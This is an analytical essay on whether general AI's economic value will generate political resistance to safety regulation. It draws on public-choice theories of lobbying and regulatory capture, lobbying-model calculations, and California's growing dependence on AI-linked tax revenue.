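# Will economically valuable general AI create political resistance to safety regulation?

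## What is the claim, and what would show it right or wrong?

Governments regulate many products that can kill people if badly designed, such as cars, aircraft and drugs. Whether they will do the same for artificial intelligence (AI) depends partly on politics. One common claim is that safety rules will meet growing resistance once AI is useful across the whole economy, because the people and governments who profit from it will oppose anything that slows it down.

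Suppose a company sells one AI service that can draft a will, interpret a blood test and plan a pension. It does these jobs as well as a lawyer, a doctor and a financial adviser would, at a small fraction of their fees. Researchers then discover that its underlying model can also help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a legislature considers a bill that would forbid the release of the next version until an outside laboratory has tested it. The company would lose sales during the delay, customers would wait longer for a better service, and the government would collect tax revenue later. According to the claim, these losses lead to donations, votes and pressure on legislators that delay or weaken the bill.

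The service in this example is a general AI system, which can do many kinds of intellectual work, including work its makers did not specially build it for. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) explains in *Keep the Future Human* that a narrow system does one task or works in one field, such as reading scans or playing chess, and its makers must retrain it for anything new. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a general system at or above human level across most fields, but definitions vary in strictness. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses one from the International AI Safety Report, under which AGI "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems at the level of top experts in essentially everything, a standard no human meets. The claim doesn't depend on either definition, since a system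 well short of AGI could earn a great deal in law, medicine and finance at once.

Safety regulation here means binding rules to prevent serious harm from AI systems. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposes that qualified third parties test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. They would test for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, and companies would have to report safety incidents promptly. Amodei discusses help for workers who lose their jobs, such as wage insurance, separately. Rules on jobs, copyright or the siting of data centers have different supporters and opponents from safety rules, so the defeat of one kind of rule is poor evidence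 about whether another will pass.

A constituency is a group with a shared stake in a policy and some way of making politicians take notice. A million people who save money on legal advice by using AI have a shared stake, but they become a constituency only when they write to legislators, join an organisation or change their votes.

### The claim in five steps

1. General capability earns large profits, because a company can sell the same product in many markets. Aguirre describes the prize as a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion in annual output.
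2. Governments gain revenue from those profits and from the growth that comes with them.
3. Users gain cheap services and like the politicians who protect them.
4. Companies are tempted to evade rules that cost them money.
5. Safety rules therefore come later, and are weaker, than the risk warrants.

Any of the first four steps could hold without the fifth. Companies might earn enormous sums and still lose in the legislature, as rich industries sometimes do. Evasion differs from the other items on the list because it begins only after a law has passed. A country could have strict rules and still have little safety in practice. Judging whether regulation is "later and weaker than the risk warrants" also requires some agreement about the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that experts disagree on how probable the dangers are. Someone who thinks the dangers are unlikely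 will consider a weakened bill sensible.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei put forward a version of the first two steps. He argued that data centers already make up a substantial part of US economic growth, and that this ties the financial interests of technology companies to the political interests of the government. He saw the results in the companies' reluctance to criticise the government and in the government's support for what he called extreme anti-regulatory policies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his warning that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very hard to restrain it at all. His account has some value as evidence because he deals with both the companies and the government, but he doesn't measure how much the growth figures influenced any official.

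### Where the idea comes from

Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt made this argument in 2012, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They looked for a historical case in which an advanced economy had slowed a technology that was vaguely defined, had obvious economic benefits in the short to medium term, was present in many industries, and posed long-term, speculative dangers. They struggled to find one. They contrasted this with nuclear power, which governments did slow. Its perceived benefit was modest, it belonged to one sector, it was clear what the rules covered, and the risks were immediate.

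They also described what would happen if a government tried a ban. Wall Street firms would not give up AI trading systems while foreign competitors kept theirs. If a ban passed anyway, they doubted anyone would stop a hedge fund programmer from secretly replacing the approved formula with better machine-learning code. Other countries would speed up to win the business.

Goertzel and Pitt were building their own AGI system, OpenCog, and recommended developing AGI sooner rather than later, so the conclusion suited them. More important, they were writing about bans and deliberate slowdowns. Safety regulation can be less restrictive than a ban. Aviation law, for example, grounds unsafe aircraft without abolishing flight. Even if nobody will prohibit AI, governments might still require inspections.

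*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) brought the argument into the academic literature on AI risk and supplied the economic half of the claim. The survey came out as a technical report of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 and in a journal in December 2014, according to Sotala's page on the paper. Employers automate when a machine costs less than a salary, and narrow systems were already doing this. For example, the survey mentions programs that find relevant legal documents and so replace lawyers and legal aides. But engineers often have to redesign a narrow system for each new task. A system that could learn many tasks without such re-engineering would make replacing workers "much cheaper and more profitable". The incentive also grows as narrow systems take over routine tasks, because the remaining work, which requires flexibility, becomes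 a larger share of the economy and the reward for a general system rises.

They are more cautious about regulation than the five steps. They thought AGI rules unlikely in the near future because mainstream academics did not take the threat seriously. They added that legislation tends to lag behind technology, and that rules on particular applications would probably not extend to basic AGI research. They attribute Goertzel and Pitt's view to Goertzel and Pitt, and say themselves that regulation needs support among the people it binds, because developers who find the rules an annoyance may follow the letter and defeat the purpose. They also expect established interest groups to have economic reasons to lobby for "either furthering or retarding AGI development", which makes the success of regulation uncertain. Their discussion of regulation does not mention tax revenue or grateful voters. They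 are "generally supportive of regulation", and point out that many technologies have come under international rules.

So the early literature contains the first step, part of the fourth, and a fifth step with its direction left open. It also contains rival explanations for weak rules that are unrelated to profit. Law may lag because legislatures are slow or because the danger still looks speculative. If disbelief was the obstacle, rules should tighten as the dangers become visible, but they should change much less if money was the obstacle. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the dangers were now visible, citing the ability of his company's Claude Mythos Preview model to threaten computer security.

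### Why generality matters

Only one industry has a stake in a program that reads medical scans. Its maker and the hospitals that buy it would fight a burdensome rule, some radiologists might welcome one, and a legislator with neither the maker nor those hospitals in their district can ignore the issue. The advice service has customers in every industry, and a rule on the underlying model would affect all of them at once.

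General AI also threatens workers in every industry. Amodei observes that entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so workers could move to the other two fields if a technology disrupted only one, but not if AI disrupted all three. His point is about labour markets, but it has a political consequence, because people who cannot move to another occupation have more reason to fight for the one they have. Generality enlarges both the camp that gains from AI and the camp threatened by it. It does not by itself determine which is better organised, or whether frightened workers will ask for safety rules or something else.

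Customers may also have less at stake than the claim assumes. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which governments forbid training runs above a certain size but people can keep using existing models. Users of the advice service would keep what they have and miss only an improvement, which gives them less reason to protest than losing the service would. Investors who paid for data centers expecting continued progress would lose more. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who wants governments to keep the option of restraint, still judges that society's dependence on AI and public support for it are difficult to reverse, while the influence of AI companies is reversible. If he is right, the third step matters more than the first in the long run, and rules are easier to pass before people have built their work around the technology.

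At least one policy proposal depends on the distinction between limited and general systems. Aguirre wants governments to halt systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and to encourage what he calls tool AI. He would cap the computation used to train and run a system, and impose strict liability on those who build systems with that combination, but not on makers of more limited ones. His permitted tools include narrow AI and also general systems of roughly average human ability, provided people can reliably control them, so the advice service might still be allowed in some form. He would forbid the wholesale replacement of human workers, which is where he thinks the great profit lies. He says companies could still innovate and make money within the limits, and that political and social will is what is missing.

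Goertzel and Pitt doubted that legislators could write any such line into law. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests for progress toward AGI and reached no definitive conclusion. A cap on computation partly avoids this difficulty, because officials can measure computation without defining intelligence. But developers keep learning to use computation more efficiently. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, so legislators would have to keep lowering the cap against resistance from a growing industry.

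### What to look for

Each part of the claim has observations that would support it and others that would count against it.

| What to watch | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety bills | Industry pressure blocks them or strips out binding duties | They pass with testing, audits or release limits intact |
| Government reasoning | Officials cite revenue or growth when they drop a rule | Governments that earn much from AI regulate it strictly anyway |
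| Users | They organise against safety rules | They stay passive, or ask for rules |
| Elections | Candidates win by promising to protect AI | Candidates win by promising to restrain it |
| Company conduct | Firms skip tests, hide incidents or move to avoid the law | Firms comply, or campaign for binding rules |

A weakened bill supports the claim only if somebody with money at stake weakened it. Amodei says that Anthropic preferred transparency rules to stricter ones in the early years because nobody yet knew which tests would catch the real dangers. A legislator with no stake in AI profits could have reasoned the same way. The useful evidence is how the bill changed between introduction and enactment, and a record of who asked for the changes.

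A speech about growth can show that a government has a motive to resist safety regulation, but evidence of an effect would have to be a rule that was abandoned or softened. Britain's Labour government has made growth its leading mission, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer has called AI the way to secure it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) infers that ministers could come to favour lighter rules and accept more risk in exchange for growth, but adds that regulation does not always hinder growth.

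Some company support for regulation is evidence against the claim. Anthropic backed three state laws (SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois) and now asks for binding tests. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, describes the three laws as transparency legislation, which burdens a developer much less than a blocked release. When he published the stricter proposal, Axios expected critics to accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Support is stronger counter-evidence when the rule would hurt the company backing it, and when its rivals back it too.

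People who are angry about AI do not necessarily support safety rules. Barnett acknowledges that job losses and criminal misuse may offset users' gratitude. Amodei also expects a backlash, but says much of it is aimed at issues such as data centers' water use. If a candidate wins by opposing a data center, that shows AI can lose votes, but it is little evidence that voters want models tested for whether they can help build biological weapons.

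*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, points out that AI can become a political issue before stable groups of winners and losers have formed. A safety law passed while few people depend on AI is therefore weak evidence against the claim, and so is the absence of a users' movement today. Comparisons across time and place would be stronger evidence, showing whether rules weaken as AI earns more and whether the governments that earn most from it regulate it least. Rule-breaking will be the last sign to appear, because the rules have to exist first. It will also be the hardest to detect, because a developer can defeat the purpose of a testing law while following its letter, leaving no violation on record.

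## How can an industry outweigh a public that wants safety rules?

Laws that cost a few companies money and make everyone else safer often fail, even in a democracy, where the companies have hardly any votes. Economists and political scientists have several explanations of why these laws often fail and why some pass. To compare these explanations, suppose a law would make five AI companies pay for outside tests before each release, at a cost of $2 billion each, or $10 billion in all. The public would gain $25 billion from the lower risk of disaster, or $100 per adult in a country of 250 million adults. The country as a whole would be $15 billion better off.

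### Why a few companies organise more easily than a whole public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. The testing law would protect every adult, including those who gave nothing to the campaign for it. Each person is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding, and if most people do so, there is no campaign.

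Suppose a serious campaign costs $50 million. One company with $2 billion at stake could pay for the whole campaign against the law and still expect to profit if the campaign cut the law's chance of passing by more than 2.5 percentage points. A citizen with $100 at stake who gave $20 to the other side would break even only if that $20 alone raised the law's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. The five companies can also see which of them isn't contributing, which 250 million people can't do.

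Olson knew that some large groups do organise. They usually offer members benefits that outsiders cannot have, such as insurance or a professional journal, and use the dues to pay for lobbying. Associations of doctors and lawyers work this way, so a profession that feels threatened by AI already has an organisation with staff and money. People who want to avoid dying in a pandemic have no comparable association. Still, many people give to environmental groups without expecting a personal return, so a large group with a diffuse interest can sometimes overcome its disadvantage.

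### What industries want from the state

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler applied this kind of reasoning to regulation in *The theory of economic regulation*. He treated the government's power to coerce as a resource that industries compete for, and concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". An industry might want a subsidy, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, or legally fixed prices. Many economists at the time assumed instead that governments regulate to protect the public.

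Stigler starts from the difference between voting and shopping. A traveller chooses between train and plane on every trip, but a voter chooses a representative every few years, with one vote to cover dozens of issues. Learning about any one issue takes time and almost never changes the election result. If a representative denies ten large industries their favours, all ten will work to replace him, and he can't count on grateful consumers to keep him in office. Industries can also help parties get the votes and resources they need. Stigler concluded that the political system carries out the strong preferences of majorities, and many of those of minorities, but disregards weak preferences even when nearly everyone shares them. On this account, the public will probably lose if it only mildly favours AI testing, but may well win if it is frightened.

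Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-haul freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits were higher where farmers had more trucks, where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances, and where roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation among states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler's second test, on the dates when states began to license occupations, gave weaker results, which he called "not robust".

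Most of his cases concern rules that an industry wanted. He regarded burdensome rules as exceptions that the same theory could explain, because an organised group that expects to lose from a measure can weaken, delay or prevent it. For example, states with many livestock licensed veterinarians later than other states. The veterinarians' customers were farmers, who had a clear interest in keeping fees down. The AI companies in the invented case are, like the farmers, an organised group that expects to lose from a measure.

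Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, gave the theory a more general form in 1976. In his model, a politician wants as much support as possible from producers and voters combined, and tightens a rule until one more step would lose as much support from producers as it gained from voters. Usually neither side gets everything it wants, so the testing law might pass with a shorter testing period or smaller fines. Peltzman also expected politicians to share an industry's gains with the public, so that regulation would favor producers in recessions and consumers in booms. This complicates the claim that valuable AI will create resistance to safety rules, because a richer industry has more money to resist rules but can also give up more before it is seriously hurt.

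### Where a rule against catastrophe belongs

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that regulation involves more than one kind of politics, and he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread over many.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as employers and unions do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody has to rouse the public against an organised industry, as in car safety |
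| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: an industry gets a favour that few people notice, such as protection from new competitors | Majoritarian politics: most people pay and most expect to gain, as with state pensions |

Like car safety rules, a rule against catastrophic AI risk would benefit everyone while a handful of companies paid for it. Wilson used "entrepreneur" for someone who makes a neglected public interest politically urgent, often after a scandal or accident, as the campaigner Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. Wilson took the passage of such laws as evidence that industry doesn't always get its way.

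AI is a harder case than cars in some respects. If the danger is human extinction, most of the people who would benefit from preventing it are not yet born, so they cannot vote, donate or campaign. People alive now may never learn that a rule saved them, in which case the legislators who passed it get no credit. Car crashes, by contrast, leave survivors and relatives who can testify. But if people alive now believe that AI threatens them and their children, their own safety may be reason enough to support a rule.

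Wilson's classification can also change as AI spreads, because it depends on the costs and benefits that people perceive. If small businesses come to believe that testing will make their AI services more expensive, the costs no longer seem to fall on just five companies, and the politics becomes more majoritarian. Lobbyists therefore have good reason to present a cost to developers as a cost to everyone. If banks decide that untested models expose them to hacking, the rule gains organised beneficiaries with money. Both changes are more likely with general AI, because so many industries use it.

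### How much would it cost to defeat the law?

None of these theories puts a number on an industry's influence. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1994, built a model that can. It deals with tariffs, but the reasoning carries over. The government tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

G = C + aW

C is the money that lobbies contribute, W is the welfare of the whole population in dollars, and a is the weight the government puts on a dollar of welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. If a is 10, the government will do $1 of harm to the country only for at least $10 in contributions.

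In the invented case, defeating the law costs the public $25 billion and saves the companies $10 billion. W includes the companies' profits, so it falls by $15 billion. Politicians will accept no less than a × $15 billion for defeating the law, and the companies will pay no more than the $10 billion the law would cost them. They can strike a deal only if a is below 10/15, or about 0.67. The companies would gain by paying the minimum of $7.5 billion when a is 0.5, but not the minimum of $15 billion when a is 1.

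The same reasoning applies to any law that costs the companies L and benefits the public by B. The companies can profitably buy its defeat only if L/B is greater than a/(1 + a). As a increases, this threshold rises toward 1, the point at which the law costs the companies as much as it benefits the public.

Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, estimated the weight from American trade barriers in 1983. They compared manufacturing industries that made large political contributions with those that made small ones, adjusting for each industry's imports and how strongly its buyers reacted to price. The pattern of protection broadly fitted the model, but the estimated weight was about 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, which makes a about 49. At that value, the five companies would have to pay $735 billion to avoid a $10 billion cost. They could profitably block the law only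 if it cost them more than $24.5 billion, nearly as much as the public would gain from it. Goldberg and Maggi could still reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare.

Gawande and Bandyopadhyay (2000), in *Is Protection for Sale?*, also tested the model on American data. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2005), in *Lobbying Competition Over Trade Policy*, describe both studies' estimates of *a* as very high and hard to square with the amount of lobbying observed. They suspected that earlier studies had credited politicians with concern for the public when opposing lobbies were in fact blocking each other. Steelmakers want tariffs on steel, for example, while carmakers lobby against them. If their efforts cancel out, trade stays free even when small contributions could sway politicians. Once they allowed for industries that buy each other's products, the American estimate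 of *a* fell from 54 to 21. At that value, defeating the testing law would still cost about $317 billion.

All these figures warrant caution. Goldberg and Maggi's estimates also imply that lobbies represented between 84 and 88 percent of the population, which is hard to believe. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2010), in *A Quantile-based Test of Protection for Sale Model*, applied a different method to Gawande and Bandyopadhyay's data and found no evidence for the model. Results also vary a good deal between studies. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2009), in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, put *a* at 0.16 for Bangladesh, while their other study gives 1.75 from much the same formula, before any allowance for rival lobbies. The estimates still support a rough ranking, in which richer countries have higher values. The 2009 estimates fall below 0.67 only in a few poor countries, such as Nepal,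 Ethiopia and Malawi, and the companies that train the most capable AI models are not based in those countries.

Research on campaign contributions points the same way. In "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003), the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued that if contributions bought policy at a good price, companies with billions at stake would have given far more than they did. Most of the money came from individuals, and the researchers thought these people gave much as they might to any cause they enjoy taking part in. They also reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four cases, the money had no statistically significant effect or seemed to work in the wrong direction. The article predates super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections and that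 AI investors now fund, so its conclusion may no longer hold for the largest donors.

Taken together, these studies count against the simplest version of the claim, in which AI companies grow rich and use their money to defeat good laws. In a rich democracy, that would seldom be worth the money. The studies suggest that successful resistance is more plausible when a law's costs are close to its benefits, because a little pressure can then decide the outcome.

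The model also assumes that W is known, but with AI it isn't. Economists can estimate what a tariff costs consumers, but nobody can observe the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If officials come to believe that the testing law would bring the public only $9 billion in safety, they will think it does more harm than good, and even a government that cares only about the public's welfare will drop it without any payment from the industry. Even an industry that could never afford $735 billion can easily pay for experts who say the danger is small, and those experts may be sincere and may be right.

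### Influence that needs no payment

The political scientist Charles Lindblom observed in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and the article "The Market as Prison" (1982) that governments depend on private companies for investment and jobs but cannot order them to invest. A policy that lowers profits may lead companies to invest less. Unemployment then rises, voters blame the government, and officials learn to avoid such policies in advance. Later writers call this influence structural power. Companies can have it without lobbying or coordinating, because each is only looking after its own business.

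A finance minister might reject an AI testing law before anyone drafts it, for fear that developers would build their next data center in another country. Amodei describes this kind of structural power when he argues that data-center investment ties the government's interests to those of technology companies. Structural power is difficult to prove because there is often little record of why a law was never proposed. Officials may have feared losing investment, but they may equally have thought the law was a bad idea or never considered it.

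Lindblom's argument does not hold in every case. In 1970 the US Congress passed both a strict Clean Air Act and a law creating a federal agency for workplace safety, although each imposed large costs on business. Structural power is weak when companies cannot escape a rule by moving. A testing law that covers every model sold in a large market applies wherever the developer trains the model, and leaving that market would usually cost more than the test. Data centers are also hard to move once built. Structural power also fails when officials expect voters to punish them more for a disaster than for a lost investment.

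Expertise gives industry another advantage. Pepper Culpepper, also a political scientist, studied the rules on hostile corporate takeovers in several European countries and Japan for *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). These rules determine who controls large companies, but they are technical and few voters follow them. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, under governments of both the left and the right, a pattern Culpepper called quiet politics. Legislators had little to gain from mastering the subject, so they deferred to people who knew it, and journalists relied on the same people.

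AI testing has many of the same features. A law might have to specify how much computation triggers a test, which abilities to measure, and what result is bad enough to stop a release. AI companies hold much of the knowledge needed to make those choices. Carvão, Adler and colleagues note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) that an industry can steer regulation without corruption when it knows more than its regulators, when staff move between the two, or when it can influence which questions reach the agenda. An official who asks a developer how a test works may get an honest answer and also adopt the developer's view of what is practical.

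Culpepper found that business loses much of the advantage it has in quiet politics when an issue becomes salient, meaning that voters consider it when choosing whom to support. Politicians then have a reason to learn the subject, hire their own experts and oppose the industry in public. Executive pay became one such issue.

The model of contributions leads to a similar conclusion. Gawande and colleagues in their 2009 study used a version in which parties compete for votes and spend lobbies' money on winning over people who don't follow policy. In that version a is proportional to

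((1 − α)/α) × (f/h)

where α is the share of voters who are uninformed, f is larger when voters see little difference between the parties apart from the policy in question, and h measures how easily campaign spending sways the uninformed. Suppose that a is 49 when half of the voters are informed. If only 10 percent are informed and nothing else changes, a falls to about 5.4. If only 1 percent are, it falls to about 0.5, and the five companies can profitably buy the law's defeat after all.

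This calculation stretches the model, because the study compared countries rather than issues within one country. It found that governments gave more weight to welfare where more of the population was informed, and less where advertising was more effective. If the same holds across issues, contributions could matter a great deal for an obscure clause in a testing law and very little for a widely discussed law.

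The public can also focus on jobs and overlook testing standards, and its attention fades. After an accident, a legislature may pass a broad law and leave an agency to settle the details two years later. By then, most of the people still following the subject may work for the companies the agency regulates.

### Could the largest companies want regulation?

Stigler's theory also predicts that every industry with enough political power will try to keep out new competitors, which seems to contradict the claim. For example, the US board that regulated airlines had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. An AI company that already employs hundreds of safety researchers might likewise welcome a law that its smaller rivals can't afford to obey.

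Safety rules can favor large companies over small ones without anyone intending it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two of Peltzman's examples. Proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can afford it much more easily than small innovators. The bank safety rules in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act led many smaller banks to leave the business. In AI, a $50 million compliance program would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that sells $50 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that sells $100 million.

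In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, applies this argument to AI. He expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He also disputes the idea that regulation comes too late. He sees a pattern, from the printing press to video games, in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then regulate it, often too soon and too harshly. He would rely mostly on general laws on negligence, fraud and contract, which courts can adapt case by case.

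His history is evidence that profitable technologies do not always escape regulation. But many of his examples, such as comic books, films and video games, provoked fears about morals and taste, and a law passed in a moral panic is a poor guide to how legislators treat a danger of mass death. His remedy is also poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because courts award damages after harm has occurred, and a catastrophe could leave a developer unable to pay or nobody left to sue it.

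Stigler's own article also gives evidence that politics can favour small firms. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners quotas worth 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8 percent. Stigler's explanation was that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Legislators would follow the same pattern if they exempted small AI developers from testing.

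The two predictions can both be true of different companies, or of one company and different rules. A developer might support a testing requirement it already meets and oppose one that could block its next release. The specific provisions a company asks for are therefore better evidence of which prediction fits than its public support for "regulation". If it asked for the same expensive license for everyone, regardless of size or risk, that would suggest it wants to keep rivals out. If it asked to remove penalties, postpone deadlines or let companies test themselves, that would suggest it wants weaker rules.

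### What would prove capture?

Critics of either kind of influence often call it regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has turned regulation away from the public's interest and toward its own. The term is now associated with Stigler, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used it in his 1971 article. A retrospective essay in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in the article, the first of which is that it overclaims. The essay's main example is the sentence about industries acquiring regulation, which states a general rule although Stigler's evidence came from trucking, oil and licensing.

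Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), complained that scholars and journalists often allege capture without proving it. They wanted accusers to first say what policy would have served the public, with reasons that others can dispute, and then show that the actual policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted. They also wanted evidence that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it, not just that companies lobbied and liked the result.

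The first requirement is the hardest to meet for AI, because experts disagree about the risk. The third depends on records that companies and officials may not publish, such as meeting notes and draft amendments. A demanding standard will therefore miss some real cases, particularly where structural power deterred officials before anyone lobbied them. But under a loose standard, every weak rule would count as proof of industry influence, so the claim about AI would be impossible to refute.

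Carpenter also distinguished capture that uses regulation to shut out competitors from what he called corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that constrain it. The claim about AI mostly concerns corrosive capture. He and Moss added that capture comes in degrees, and a partly captured regulator may still do more good than none. Suppose the five companies persuade the legislature to cut the testing period in the invented law from six months to three. If three months is long enough to find the dangerous abilities, the public has lost nothing and there has been no capture, however hard the companies lobbied. If it is too short, there may have been capture, but the public could still be safer than with no testing.

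## What do governments gain by protecting the AI industry?

Structural power works only on officials who would lose something if companies did badly. Governments gain from AI through taxes, economic growth, payments on chip sales and shares in technology companies. These gains go to different officials, and some depend little on whether a developer must test its models.

### Taxes on employees and investors

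The effect of AI on public money is easiest to see in California, home to Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office reported in *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) that tax revenue had grown by over 30 percent in three years and personal income tax revenue by nearly 50 percent. The state had just raised its revenue forecast by about $16 billion, and the office attributed almost all of the increase to higher income tax revenue, driven by enthusiasm about AI and the related stock market boom. By November the office expected revenue to exceed the June estimates by another $11 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026).

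Little of the increase came from taxes on company profits. For 2025–26 the Legislative Analyst's Office expected $152.4 billion from personal income tax and $45.3 billion from corporation tax. Technology companies pay employees partly in stock, which the state taxes as ordinary income, and investors pay tax on their gains when they sell. The State of California's *Revenue Estimates* of May 2026 put capital gains at $287 billion in 2025, more than double the 2023 figure. The same document lowered the forecast for corporation tax by $1.6 billion, excluding an optional tax that some business owners pay in place of income tax. AI can therefore raise a government's revenue long before AI companies make much profit, because investors pay now for profits they expect later. That revenue can also disappear before the profits arrive if investors stop expecting them.

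AI's contribution to this revenue is hard to estimate. Stock pay at a dozen large technology companies supplied about 10 percent of California's income-tax withholding in 2025, up from just over 6 percent three years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California’s growing dependence on AI tax revenue creates budget volatility* (2026). But the dozen include Apple, Intel and PayPal, which would employ many people in the state even without an AI boom.

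Officials who would otherwise have to cut spending gain the most. CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom's June 2026 budget relied largely on revenue from the AI boom to delay major cuts to health care, especially for undocumented immigrants. Jacqui Irwin, a member of the State Assembly, told Capitol Weekly that "the state budget is at the mercy of the stock market." Patients therefore have a stake in Nvidia's share price, even if they have never used an AI model.

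A safety rule would threaten this revenue if it caused a large fall in share prices. California's finance officials estimated that a market fall of more than 20 percent in 2026, with no recovery before January, could leave the state between $15 billion and $20 billion short of its forecast. The hypothetical testing law from the previous section would cost five companies $10 billion in total, and shares in the largest technology companies often gain or lose more than that in a day. Investors valued Nvidia alone at more than $4 trillion at the end of 2025. A ban on training larger models could lower share prices much more, because investors expect years of further progress.

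California has also responded to its dependence in ways that don't protect the industry, by trying to collect more of the industry's money and by preparing to live without it. In the same May budget, Newsom proposed a permanent limit on business tax credits, worth $1.7 billion in 2027–28, and a sales tax on downloaded and online software, worth $900 million a year. The Legislative Analyst advised saving the windfall, and in November voters approved a measure that lets the state build a larger reserve. Newsom had already signed SB 53, the transparency law for frontier developers, in September 2025. But California has not yet adopted a rule that could block a model release, so nobody knows whether it would accept such a rule if investors feared it.

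### Growth and household wealth

National leaders care more about growth than about any single tax. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Three Federal Reserve economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), estimate in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that spending on AI contributed about 0.73 percentage points of that, or a third, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). They warn that precise measurement is difficult because the national accounts have no separate line for AI and American companies import much of the equipment, which doesn't count toward domestic output.

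Other estimates differ widely. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39 percent of growth in the third quarter of 2025 to AI-related investment, according to the technology site Mugglehead. The consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics attributed only 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5 percent average growth over the first three quarters of that year to AI-related sectors, or 12 percent, as Fortune (2026) reported. Even an accurate estimate would overstate what the country would lose without AI, because data centers use workers and money that other projects could have used. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that investment in other buildings has been falling since the start of 2025.

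AI also affects growth through household wealth, because people spend more when their shares rise. A calculation in Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) suggests that GDP growth would be around two-thirds of a percentage point lower if real household wealth stopped growing in 2026. A fall of about 7 percent in the main US share index between June and December would be enough to stop that growth in wealth. The richest tenth of American households own the great majority of shares, but public pension funds also expose state and local governments to losses. These funds promise teachers and police officers fixed pensions, so governments have to contribute more when investments do badly.

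Growth and wealth matter most to the president and the party in power, because voters often blame them for a recession. In November 2025 President Donald Trump gave growth as a reason to oppose state regulation, arguing that AI investment made the US economy the "hottest" in the world and that a patchwork of state rules could slow it. In the same social media post he warned that the patchwork would let China catch up, so it is unclear from the post which reason mattered more to him.

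A testing rule would probably threaten only a small part of the growth. If it had reduced AI's contribution in the first quarter of 2026 by a tenth, the economy would have grown by about 2.03 percent instead of 2.1. A finance ministry might also want the tests, because a serious AI accident could frighten investors far more than a three-month delay. But officials can confidently include only the delay in next year's forecast, because the accident might never happen.

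### Payments on chip sales and shares in companies

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licenses. That December, Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, if the government received a 25 percent share. In January 2026 the administration imposed the 25 percent as a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad.

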